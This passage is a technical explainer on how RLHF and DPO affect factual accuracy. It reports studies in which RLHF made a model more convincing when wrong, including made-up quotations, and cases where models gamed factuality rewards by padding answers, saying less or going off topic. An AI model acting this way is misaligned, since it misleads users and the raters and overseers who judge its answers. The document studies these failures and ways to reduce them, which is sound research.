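Here y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the gap between their rewards into the probability that a person prefers y_w. A gap of zero gives a probability of 50%, and a gap of 0.85 gives 70%.

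Reinforcement learning then tunes the language model π to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average is taken over many prompts and over answers sampled from π. π_ref is a frozen copy of the instruction-tuned model, KL measures how far π's probabilities have moved from those of π_ref, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. The penalty stops the model from drifting into text that the reward model cannot score reliably. It should also protect some facts that the instruction-tuned model already recalls, much like the penalty in Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation.

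Mathematically, the best possible model under this objective is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) ÷ Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Truth affects the result only through π_ref and the raters' choices.

### The DPO loss

DPO aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula above to express the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities:

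r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) is very expensive to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt and cancels when one reward is compared with the other. Substituting this expression into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss for one pair:

L_DPO = −log σ(β · log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β · log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

As Lambert points out, DPO learns a reward model that is implicit in the language model. An answer's implicit reward is high if training has made it much more likely than it was under the reference model, π_ref.

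### A false answer that wins

Suppose raters compare two answers to a prompt asking who edited *Oppenheimer*. The correct answer is just "Jennifer Lame". The false one names Lee Smith and adds that he has worked with the director, Christopher Nolan, since *Batman Begins*. It sounds well informed because Smith did edit that film and several of Nolan's later ones. Suppose 70% of raters choose the false answer, and the instruction-tuned model gives the correct answer 60% of the time and the false one 5% of the time.

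To match the raters' preferences, the reward model must score the false answer 0.85 higher than the true one. Training to the optimum then multiplies the odds of the false answer against the true one by e^(0.85/β).

| β | Factor | Result at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | True answer 5 times as likely as the false one |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | True answer twice as likely |
| 0.1 | 4,800 | False answer 400 times as likely |

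The false answer becomes more likely than the true one when β is below about 0.34, and 0.1 is a common setting for DPO. Real training stops well short of the optimum, so the table is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. Even so, a model that usually gave the right answer can learn to give the wrong one. Preference training can lower the probability of a true answer directly, whereas instruction tuning lowers it only as a side effect of raising the probability of another answer.

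With the same 70–30 split of votes, DPO has the same optimum. But many datasets record only one verdict per pair. If that verdict favours Smith, the false answer, the DPO loss keeps falling as long as Smith becomes more probable relative to the true answer. If training doubles the false answer's probability to 10% and halves the true answer's to 30%, the loss at β = 0.1 only falls from 0.69 to 0.63, so it still pushes the model strongly in the same direction.

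The two methods also learn different things from the pair. In RLHF, the reward model learns which features preferred answers share across thousands of comparisons, such as a named collaborator or a longer explanation. The language model then answers other prompts, and the reward model scores those answers without any person checking. A general preference for impressive detail can therefore affect answers on every subject, while a single misjudgement about *Oppenheimer* has little effect.

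DPO directly adjusts the probabilities of the two recorded answers to a question, and it affects other questions only through shared weights. Its loss depends only on how much one answer's probability has changed relative to the other's. Suppose the false answer was the preferred one. If its probability drops from 5% to 2.5% and the true answer's drops from 60% to 15%, the loss still goes down, even though both answers have become less likely. The probability they lose goes to answers that nobody has compared, which may be worse than either.

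*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) compares DPO's implicit reward model with a separately trained one at sizes of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The implicit model was consistently worse at judging new pairs of responses. This favours RLHF if the aim is to predict what raters like, but it is weak evidence about which method is more truthful, because a reward model that predicted raters' preferences perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes.

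### Why raters choose false answers

Labellers can check only some of what they read. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI prioritised helpfulness when collecting the training data, and asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. Labellers agreed about 73% of the time, and reward models trained on some labellers' rankings predicted other labellers' choices about 70% of the time. With so much disagreement, a reward model mostly learns tendencies that recur in many pairs, and an error that few labellers notice, such as a wrong date, barely affects the data.

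Length and a confident tone are much easier to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. They also cite a study in which a model trained on a reward fitted to Stack Exchange upvotes learned to write longer answers of lower quality. Longer answers contain more claims that could be false, and Min and colleagues found that claims near the end of an answer were the least accurate.

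The DPO formula can add a length effect of its own. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so small changes per token add up in long answers. If training makes every token 5% more likely, a 40-token answer gains 1.95 on the log scale and a 3-token answer gains only 0.15. Slightly raising the probability of every token in a long preferred answer is therefore an easy way to reduce the loss. To counter this, some developers divide each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes DPO as particularly prone to length bias and to overfitting on noisy labels, because it lacks the smoothing effect of a separate reward model.

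A single score also doesn't show why an answer won, so the model gets no signal about which parts of it were good. A clear, well-organised answer with one wrong date can deservedly beat a muddled answer with no mistakes, but training then raises the probability of the whole winning answer, including the wrong date.

### Why comparisons can also help

Preference training also lowers the probability of bad answers, so it can correct some mistakes that imitation does not. Suppose a model sometimes names Sydney as the capital of Australia and sometimes Canberra. Almost any rater will choose Canberra, and training will then make the model less likely to repeat its own error. An instruction-tuning example about Canberra would not specifically target that error. The advantage depends on raters recognising the mistake, so it should be greatest for common misconceptions and smallest for obscure facts.

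Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, describe a similar contrast for toxic language. In their data, 5.7% of the winning answers and 8.6% of the losing ones were highly toxic. Instruction tuning on the winning answers slightly increased toxicity, because the model imitated the toxic answers too. RLHF and DPO then reduced it, because the losing answers were usually more toxic. The changes were probably within the margin of error, but the same reasoning applies to false claims if losing answers contain more of them.

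*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer case in which comparisons worked and imitation did not. The researchers had already trained their reasoning model on millions of worked answers, and training it further to imitate answers from Qwen3 32B, a larger model, made it worse. They then used answers from Qwen3 32B as the winners in DPO pairs and answers from the tiny Qwen3 0.6B as the losers, which improved performance on a wide range of benchmarks. They attribute this to the large difference in quality within each pair, which they consider more important than the quality of either answer.

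The developers treated the larger model's answer in each of these pairs as the better one, without having a person or AI judge compare the two. This avoids a judge's bias toward confident prose, and the larger model should also get more facts right. Training on these pairs could still teach the smaller model to state facts it does not know, as imitation does.

### The first evidence: InstructGPT

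OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports scores for each stage of InstructGPT, combined across several sizes of the base model, GPT-3.

| Measure | GPT-3 | After instruction tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented information (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

Instruction tuning removed most of the invented information, but RLHF then brought some of it back, more than doubling the rate. Labellers still preferred the RLHF models' answers overall, as one would expect if a single preference score allows other qualities to make up for a loss of truthfulness.

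The first row is only indirect evidence about recall. OpenAI measured invented facts in "closed-domain" tasks such as summarisation, where the prompt contains the facts and the model should not add any. A model that invents facts in a summary might also invent them in a biography written from memory, but OpenAI did not test what the model could recall from its weights.

RLHF roughly doubled the TruthfulQA score. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes the gain in answers that were both true and informative as small but significant, with a slight loss for the smallest model. When the prompt told the RLHF models to say "I have no comment" if unsure, they tended to give true but uninformative replies, while GPT-3 more often stated falsehoods. Greater caution therefore explains part of the gain, at least with that prompt.

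### RLHF and DPO from the same starting point

Li and colleagues provide one of the few direct comparisons of RLHF and DPO. They instruction-tuned three Pythia models, with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama-7B, each on about 100,000 preferred answers from Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences. They then applied each method separately to the same instruction-tuned model.

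Accuracy on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell by 25% on average across all models and both methods, and instruction tuning caused most of the fall. The 25% appears to be a relative figure, since the results caption describes the decrease as slight. Instruction tuning also slightly lowered InstructGPT's TruthfulQA score. RLHF did not cause the whole loss in either case, although people often use the term for the entire training process.

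Li and colleagues' result is weak evidence about current models. Models this old and small are unlikely to score much above the 20–25% expected from random guessing on questions with four or five options. The preferred answers also came from another language model, so the instruction-tuning step trained the models to imitate it. The study's design is more useful than its figures because it measures the damage from imitating preferred answers separately from the damage from comparing them with rejected ones.

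### Recall at each stage in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3

Two more recent open projects report scores after instruction tuning, DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) applied these stages to Llama 3.1 base models of three sizes. Its DPO stage used the version of DPO that corrects for length, and the data included answers sampled from the model itself and from other models. Ettinger and colleagues report scores after the same stages for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model.

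Each cell shows the scores after instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order. The AlpacaEval preference rates are adjusted for length.

| Model | PopQA | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 29.3 → 29.3 → 29.1 | 46.8 → 56.1 → 55.0 | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 48.6 → 46.3 → 46.5 | 55.7 → 67.9 → 67.6 | 26.3 → 49.6 → 49.8 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 55.7 → 55.4 → 55.5 | – | 30.4 → 49.8 → 51.4 |
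| Olmo 3 7B Think | 20.8 → 24.7 → 23.7 | – | 43.9 → 50.6 → 52.1 |

In Tülu 3, DPO greatly raised scores from AlpacaEval's judge but hardly affected recall of obscure facts. The largest change on PopQA was a 2.3-point drop in the 70-billion-parameter model. The prompts included worked examples, 15 for the two smaller models and 3 for the largest, so all the models had a fair chance to answer in the expected form.

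TruthfulQA scores rose by 9 and 12 points, while PopQA scores stayed flat. This fits the idea that judges can recognise a common misconception but not a wrong answer about an obscure politician.

Olmo 3 gained almost four points on PopQA from DPO. The scores are averages of three runs, so a chance result is less likely. However, the preference pairs contrasted a strong model's responses with a weak model's, so the gain is better evidence about DPO as a training method than about preferences for helpful answers. Olmo 3 Think also reasons before it answers, and better reasoning may have helped it recall facts it had already stored, as Calderon and colleagues observed in larger models.

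The final stage changed little in any of the four models. Tülu 3's rewards covered mathematics and following precise instructions, and Olmo 3 added coding and general chat. Neither project set out to reward correct recall, so the results do not show what rewarding correct answers to factual questions would do.

Differences between complete tuning recipes can be much larger than these changes. Meta's own tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 20.2 on PopQA in Lambert and colleagues' tests, nine points below Tülu 3, although both start from the same base model. They also tested Nemotron, which the chip company Nvidia made by applying more RLHF to Meta's tuned Llama 3.1 70B:

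| Model | PopQA | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 46.4 | 66.8 | 33.4 |
| Nemotron 70B | 36.4 | 62.6 | 66.1 |

Nemotron's answers were about twice as likely to win on AlpacaEval, but its PopQA score was ten points lower. The lower score suggests that the gain in popularity came with a loss of accuracy, though the models may differ only in how they phrase their replies. Lambert and colleagues warn that many of the lowest scores in their comparison come from models that ignored the format of the examples.

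Short questions also cannot show whether a model adds false details to longer answers. Some experiments find more falsehoods after ordinary preference training. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) reports that standard DPO raised Qwen2-7B's hallucination rate from 18.2% to 23.8%, and Lin, Gao and colleagues observed that conventional tuning often makes models state more falsehoods.

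### Wrong answers that convince people

RLHF can also make false answers harder to recognise. Wen and colleagues tested this with questions about long passages, each with one right and one wrong option. They first trained Llama 2 7B to imitate human answers that chose an option and argued for it. They then applied RLHF with one of two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments on this kind of task, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers.

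The researchers hired 35 experienced readers to judge whether a model's answers from before and after RLHF were correct, without telling them which were which. Each reader had the passage and three minutes per question, and earned twice as much for a correct verdict as for an incorrect one.

| Reward model | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted | All verdicts that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
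| Task-specific | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| General | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |

The model's accuracy barely improved, so almost all of the extra approval was undeserved. For a fair comparison, Wen and colleagues calculated the share of wrong answers that readers accepted using only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. With the task-specific reward, readers' mistaken verdicts rose by much more than their approval did. If accuracy stayed constant, readers must also have rejected more of the right answers, so they had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more trusting.

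The model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but its arguments were more consistent afterward. Before RLHF, the evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and the model might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. In one case after RLHF, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and a reader wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct.

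When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for being correct, its accuracy improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem was the human-preference reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The passage contained the evidence, so the experiment did not test parametric knowledge. But readers could not thoroughly check about 5,000 tokens in three minutes, so they were in much the same position as a rater who cannot look up every claim. The result is a reason to distrust human ratings as a measure of factual progress after RLHF. It also suggests a problem with collecting new preferences on the outputs of an already tuned model, because raters would be most likely to prefer the most persuasive errors again.

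### Confidence and accuracy after tuning

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it gives its answers a probability of 80%. Good calibration would let a developer reduce hallucination by withholding answers below some level of confidence. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, often ten, and compute

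ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. If half of the answers have 90% confidence but only 70% accuracy, and the other half have 60% for both, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.10.

The formula for π* suggests why preference training might harm calibration. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 60% and its only rival 40%, and these probabilities are well calibrated. If 70% of raters prefer the first answer for its style and β is 0.5, the optimum raises its probability to 89%. The raters' preference for its style doesn't make the answer more likely to be true, so the model is now overconfident by 29 percentage points.

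Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that base models can be well calibrated. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but the tuned model's matched less well. Zhao and colleagues' results for Llama 2 show a similar change, from slight underconfidence in the base model to overconfidence in the chat model. Both comparisons cover the whole tuning process, so they cannot identify which stage caused the change.

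Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, measured the stages separately with LLaMA-7B. To test factual accuracy, they had the model produce the first token of a name, such as that of a person or place, in Wikipedia text. They tuned the model on either Alpaca, whose answers came from an OpenAI model, or human-written conversations from Open Assistant, and cut the two datasets to the same size.

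Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, and more so with each pass through the data. Tuning on Alpaca worsened it most, which the researchers attribute to the dataset's repetitive examples. Accuracy stayed roughly the same, so the model's confidence changed more than its recall did. Tuning with LoRA largely avoided the loss of calibration.

Zhu and colleagues then applied RLHF to the model they had tuned on Alpaca and found no significant further decline over three epochs. This doesn't show that RLHF is harmless, because they used LoRA for RLHF to save compute, whereas instruction tuning had updated all the model's weights. LoRA had limited the damage when used for instruction tuning, so it may have done the same for RLHF. The preferences also came from GPT-4 rather than from people, and the model was already badly calibrated when RLHF began. A fairer test would use LoRA for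 both stages or for neither.

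## Training on factual accuracy in long answers

Researchers have tried using fact-checks instead of judges' preferences to make tuning favour true answers over popular ones. Most of these experiments greatly reduced the share of false claims in long answers. They also showed that a model can raise its accuracy score by writing less or drifting off the subject. Nearly all of them depend on automatic fact-checkers that make many mistakes.

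### Ranking answers by truth

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality*, build preference pairs without human labels:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, ten for a biography or six for a medical question.
2. GPT-3.5 splits each answer into separate claims.
3. Software scores every claim for truth and averages the scores over the answer.
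4. Each answer is paired with every other answer to the prompt, and the one with the higher average becomes the preferred answer. Ties drop out.
5. The model trains on the pairs with the usual DPO loss.

Ten biographies per person make 45 pairs, so the 288 people in the training set yield up to 12,960 comparisons. Checking the 2,880 training biographies by hand would have cost about $11,000 at the roughly $4 per biography that Min and colleagues paid human fact-checkers.

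Tian and colleagues tried two kinds of score in the third step. One is FActScore, in which a small Llama model decides whether the Wikipedia article supports the claim. The other needs no reference. GPT-3.5 turns a claim such as "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" into the question "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", a Llama base model answers it 20 times, and the software groups the answers that match. If a share pᵢ of the answers falls into group i, the claim's score is either the largest share or

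expected confidence = Σᵢ pᵢ²

Suppose the model gives 1955 as Yo-Yo Ma's birth year 70% of the time and 1953 the other 30%. The score is 0.7 by the simpler rule and 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58, by the formula. Neither score depends on which year the biography states, so a biography with the wrong year gets as much credit as one with the right year. This kind of training mainly teaches a model to write about things on which its answers are consistent, though those answers may be wrong.

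The table shows results for Llama 2 7B on people and medical conditions that were not in the training data. Llama-2-Chat is Meta's own assistant, trained with RLHF.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Biographies: true / false claims | Biographies: share true | Medical: true / false claims | Medical: share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 13.5 / 6.5 | 68.7% | 10.7 / 6.2 | 62.7% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 21.4 / 6.3 | 77.4% | 9.6 / 6.7 | 61.9% |
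| DPO, ranked by FActScore | 19.3 / 2.8 | 88.0% | 13.3 / 3.0 | 80.9% |
| DPO, ranked by expected confidence | 12.7 / 3.7 | 79.7% | 12.8 / 5.2 | 71.0% |

DPO models trained on answers ranked by FActScore had a share of false claims 47% lower than Llama-2-Chat's in biographies and 50% lower in medical answers. (The abstract gives 53% for biographies, which doesn't match the paper's table.) The comparison favours the new method, because Llama-2-Chat is a general assistant and the DPO models were trained on these kinds of question. When Tian and colleagues applied the same training to Llama-2-Chat, its share of true claims rose only from 77.4% to 82.1% in biographies and from 61.9% to 66.7% in medical answers. Training it on one kind of question and testing it on the other raised the share by about two points.

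Training on FActScore rankings also made the writing less fluent. GPT-4 judged the resulting model more fluent than the instruction-tuned one on only 33% of samples, compared with 80% for the model trained on expected-confidence rankings.

### Why better answers made a worse model

Even a model's top-ranked answers contain many mistakes, so taking the preferred answers from a more accurate source seems sensible. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried this in *FLAME* with biographies written by Llama 2 7B. Giving the base model Wikipedia passages raised its FActScore from 39.1 to 55.4. They then trained the model on either the biographies written with passages or those written from memory, and tested it without passages.

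| Training | FActScore | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Imitating its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Imitating retrieval-based biographies | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO on its own biographies, ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO preferring retrieval-based biographies to its own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

Training on the retrieval-based biographies produced the least accurate model, even though those biographies were more accurate. Lin and colleagues attribute this to details from Wikipedia that the model had not already learned. It was trained to produce these details without the passages they came from, so it learned to make up similar ones.

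Imitation did some harm because it trained the model on unfamiliar facts, but DPO did far more harm. The DPO pairs were also flawed because every preferred biography came from a model given passages and every rejected one came from a model without them. The loss falls when the model learns to favor any feature that distinguishes the preferred biographies, including specific detail. Biographies generated by the same model from the same prompt differ less in features other than accuracy, so their ranking reflects accuracy more closely.

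Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report an experiment in *Mask-DPO* that helps distinguish between the two explanations. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on three sets of DPO pairs and had a checker count the sentences without false statements.

| Source of the answer pairs | Share of sentences judged true |
|---|---|
| No further training | 49.2% |
| The model itself | 77.5% |
| Another model, InternLM2 7B | 59.4% |
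| The model itself, with a reference document for the preferred answer only | 39.4% |

InternLM's answers could also contain facts that Llama didn't know, but training on them still helped. Both answers in each of those pairs came from the same model under the same conditions. Only the pairs in which one answer used a document did harm, and the model trained on them wrote more than twice as many sentences as before. The mismatch within the pairs therefore seems to matter at least as much as the unfamiliar facts. It is safer for developers to use a reference to rank a model's answers than to write better answers for it.

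### Keeping answers helpful

Biographies mainly need to be accurate, but an assistant also has to write jokes and give advice. In their main experiment, Lin and colleagues therefore added factual training to a general tuning recipe for Llama 2 70B.

The ordinary recipe begins with instruction tuning on 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant. The tuned model then writes four answers to each of about 20,000 new prompts and rates them for usefulness from 1 to 5. The highest- and lowest-rated answers to each prompt form a DPO pair.

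The factuality-aware recipe changes both stages. The first stage replaces the human answers with the base model's own for prompts that call for facts, which make up about a third of the 3,200 prompts. The DPO stage adds about 4,200 pairs of answers ranked by the share of their claims that are true. Lin and colleagues discard a pair if the two answers differ by more than half a point in usefulness, so that training on accuracy doesn't also favor or penalize other qualities. Training draws equally on the usefulness pairs and the accuracy pairs.

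| Training | Preferred to ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval | FActScore, biographies | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 27.1% | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| … then ordinary DPO | 50.0% | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| … then DPO on accuracy pairs only | 40.8% | 47.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 |
| … then DPO on both kinds of pair | 51.7% | 44.9 | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Both stages factuality-aware | 51.2% | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 |

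Ordinary DPO made the model much more helpful and its biographies about a fifth longer. It added 3.5 true claims and 8.2 false ones per biography, so only 30% of the extra claims were true, compared with 44% of the claims before DPO. On another set of factual prompts, taken from AlpacaEval, it improved precision, raising the FActScore from 38.6 to 41.6. But it increased the number of false claims per answer on all three prompt sets that Lin and colleagues tested.

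The full factuality-aware recipe scored 5.6 points higher than the ordinary one on biographies, with no loss of helpfulness. The resulting model made 6.5 fewer false claims per biography and slightly more true ones. Part of the change was that it wrote less about obscure people. When asked about the actress Marianne McAndrew, the model with ordinary DPO wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the factuality-aware model gave a short answer.

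Most of the 5.6 points came from the first stage, since factuality-aware instruction tuning followed by ordinary DPO scored 46.3. This part of the result is less certain than the rest, because the same step slightly lowered accuracy in Becker and colleagues' 2026 retest. The full recipe also didn't restore the precision of the base model, which scored 53.1 with five example biographies in the prompt, although it made only about half as many claims.

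### Learning from the right sentences

Ordinary DPO reinforces some errors even when a pair of answers is ranked correctly. Suppose two biographies have ten sentences each, with eight true in the preferred one and five true in the rejected one. DPO raises the probability of the two false sentences in the preferred biography and lowers the probability of the five true sentences in the rejected one.

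Gu and colleagues remove those seven sentences from the loss. Because log-probabilities add up, DPO's comparison with the reference model splits into one term per sentence:

ℓ(s) = log(π(s | prompt and earlier sentences) / π_ref(s | prompt and earlier sentences))

Their method, Mask-DPO, keeps only the true sentences of the preferred answer y_w and the false sentences of the rejected answer y_l:

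L = −log σ(β · Σ ℓ(s) over true s in y_w − β · Σ ℓ(s) over false s in y_l)

The masked sentences stay in the text as context for later ones, but training no longer pushes their probabilities up or down directly.

A checker called ANAH-v2 labelled the sentences in the model's answers to about 8,000 training questions. Gu and colleagues then tested the model on biographies and on 177 questions about other topics. They scored its answers to the 177 questions with both ANAH-v2 and FActScore.

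| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | ANAH-v2, new questions | FActScore, new questions | FActScore, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.2% | 19.4% | 30.3% |
| Ordinary DPO on the same kind of pairs | 68.4% | 23.4% | – |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 25.6% | 39.4% |

Masking helped according to both checkers, but by very different amounts. According to ANAH-v2, which had also labelled the training data, the share of false sentences fell by more than half. According to FActScore, the share of unsupported claims in answers to the same questions fell by only about 8%. In biographies, the model made about half as many false claims (15.2 instead of 31.6) but also fewer true ones (12.2 instead of 16.8).

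Training on a wider range of topics also raised the score. One question on each of 2,682 topics gave 69.0%, while three questions on each of 894 topics gave 65.0%.

Gu and colleagues argue that the training changed what the model knows, not just how likely it is to say it. They sampled up to 256 answers per question and kept the one that ANAH-v2 rated best. The tuned model reached 94.1% and the original model 81.0%, so extra attempts did not close the gap. However, with 16 attempts, the original model scored 73.4%, above the tuned model's 70.7% with one. Training could therefore have produced much of the improvement by making the original model's occasional good answers more frequent. The rest could reflect new knowledge or a better fit to ANAH-v2's criteria.

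### Correcting misjudged pairs

Many developers already have large collections of ordinary preferences and would rather correct them than start again. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* proposes a method for this called F-DPO. GPT-4o-mini labels every answer as factual (h = 0) or hallucinated (h = 1). If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, as with the false answer about who edited *Oppenheimer*, the method swaps them. It then trains on

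L = −log σ(β · (m − λ · Δh)), with Δh = h_l − h_w

Here m is the log-ratio of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, the quantity that ordinary DPO increases. When both answers have the same label, Δh is 0 and the loss equals DPO's. When only the preferred answer is factual, Δh is 1, and the loss stays high until m exceeds λ, which the researchers set to 100.

The main effect is that the push towards the factual answer lasts longer. With β = 0.1, the push from an ordinary pair falls to 12% of its maximum by m = 20. The push from a pair whose answers differ in truth is still almost at its maximum at that point, and falls to half only at m = 100.

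The researchers tested seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They defined the hallucination rate as the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factual accuracy.

| Model | Before | Standard DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
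| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |

Standard DPO raised the rate in five of the seven models, but the training set may have made it look worse than usual. The researchers added answers with deliberately inserted errors and balanced the data across the combinations of labels, so the set may contain more pairs in which the preferred answer is false than an ordinary preference dataset would.

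F-DPO beat standard DPO in every model and improved on the starting model in all but Gemma-2-2B. In Qwen2.5-14B, standard DPO's rate was 8.0%. Swapping the misjudged pairs alone reduced it to 3.6%, and adding the λ term alone reduced it to 3.2%. F-DPO gives each long answer only one label, so it cannot separate true sentences from false ones as Mask-DPO does.

### Rewarding accuracy while the model learns

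Unlike DPO on a fixed set of pairs, online reinforcement learning scores new answers throughout training, so the training data reflects the model's current mistakes. It also creates many more opportunities for training to reinforce changes that raise the score without improving the answer.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, identify two such shortcuts. A model can say very little or answer a different question. When they asked an early version of their model who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney, said details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

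Their reward has a term against each shortcut:

R = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · B

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number of those claims that web search results support. B is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The first term measures accuracy, the second measures detail, and the third measures relevance and general quality. Chen and colleagues add 1 to T to avoid dividing by zero, but this also penalises very short answers. An answer with a single supported claim scores 0.5 on the first term, while one with nine supported claims out of ten scores 0.82.

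Training started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which first learned to imitate its own most accurate answers, each preceded by written reasoning. In the reinforcement stage, the model wrote four answers to each prompt, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely. The checker, VeriScore, originally took about two minutes per answer. Running its steps in parallel cut this to under five seconds, which made online training practical.

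The table averages six sets of prompts. GPT-4o made the comparisons in the last column.

| Reward | Share of claims true | True claims | False claims | Preferred to original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
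| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model trained with rewards for accuracy and detail had the highest precision and made 63% more true claims than the original model, but its answers were the least popular. Chen and colleagues found that it was adding true but irrelevant general statements. A researcher who looked only at true and false claims would have chosen this model as the best. Adding the relevance term to the accuracy reward lowered precision by 1.6 points but made the answers more popular than the original model's.

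DPO on pairs ranked by accuracy reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but GPT-4o preferred its answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time. Chen and colleagues credit their 54.4% preference rate to both the fuller reward and training on fresh answers. The fuller reward seems to matter more, because reinforcement learning with the accuracy reward alone, the closest match to the DPO ranking, reached 43.5%. Training on fresh answers therefore accounts for at most about a third of the 16.6-point difference, and the reward's relevance term accounts for the rest.

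*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes another approach to answers that include too little information. Before training, it prepares a checklist of relevant facts from verified statements that the base model could already generate. It then rewards answers for covering the checklist, but not for adding other details. A separate reward for truthfulness discourages false additions, and neither reward requires a web search during training.

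### Padding and caution in medical answers

*Baichuan-M3* (2026), from the Chinese company Baichuan, describes similar problems in building a medical assistant. The main reward is based on a list of criteria that a good medical answer should meet. As fewer easy points remained, an earlier model began adding rare clinical details, which increased the risk of false claims.

If training subtracts a penalty from the reward in proportion to the share of false claims, a model can reduce the penalty by adding easy true claims instead of correcting the false ones. For example, if 4 of 20 claims are false, adding 20 true ones halves the share from 20% to 10%. A strict penalty can also make the model so cautious that it leaves out useful advice.

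To prevent padding, Baichuan's software groups claims with the same meaning, counts each group once, and gives it a weight w:

R_fact = −Σ w over false or unverified claims ÷ Σ w over all claims

Baichuan weights each claim by its greatest similarity in meaning to any sentence in the answer, which is meant to reflect how central the claim is. Grouping should stop a model from gaining by repeating itself, but the weights look like a weaker defence. An easy fact in its own sentence would get a high weight because it closely matches that sentence, while a false dose in a long sentence could get a lower one.

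To prevent excessive caution, the penalty depends on how well the answer meets the medical criteria, R_task, which runs from 0 to 1:

R = R_task + g · R_fact, with g = σ(10 · (R_task − 0.85) / 0.2)

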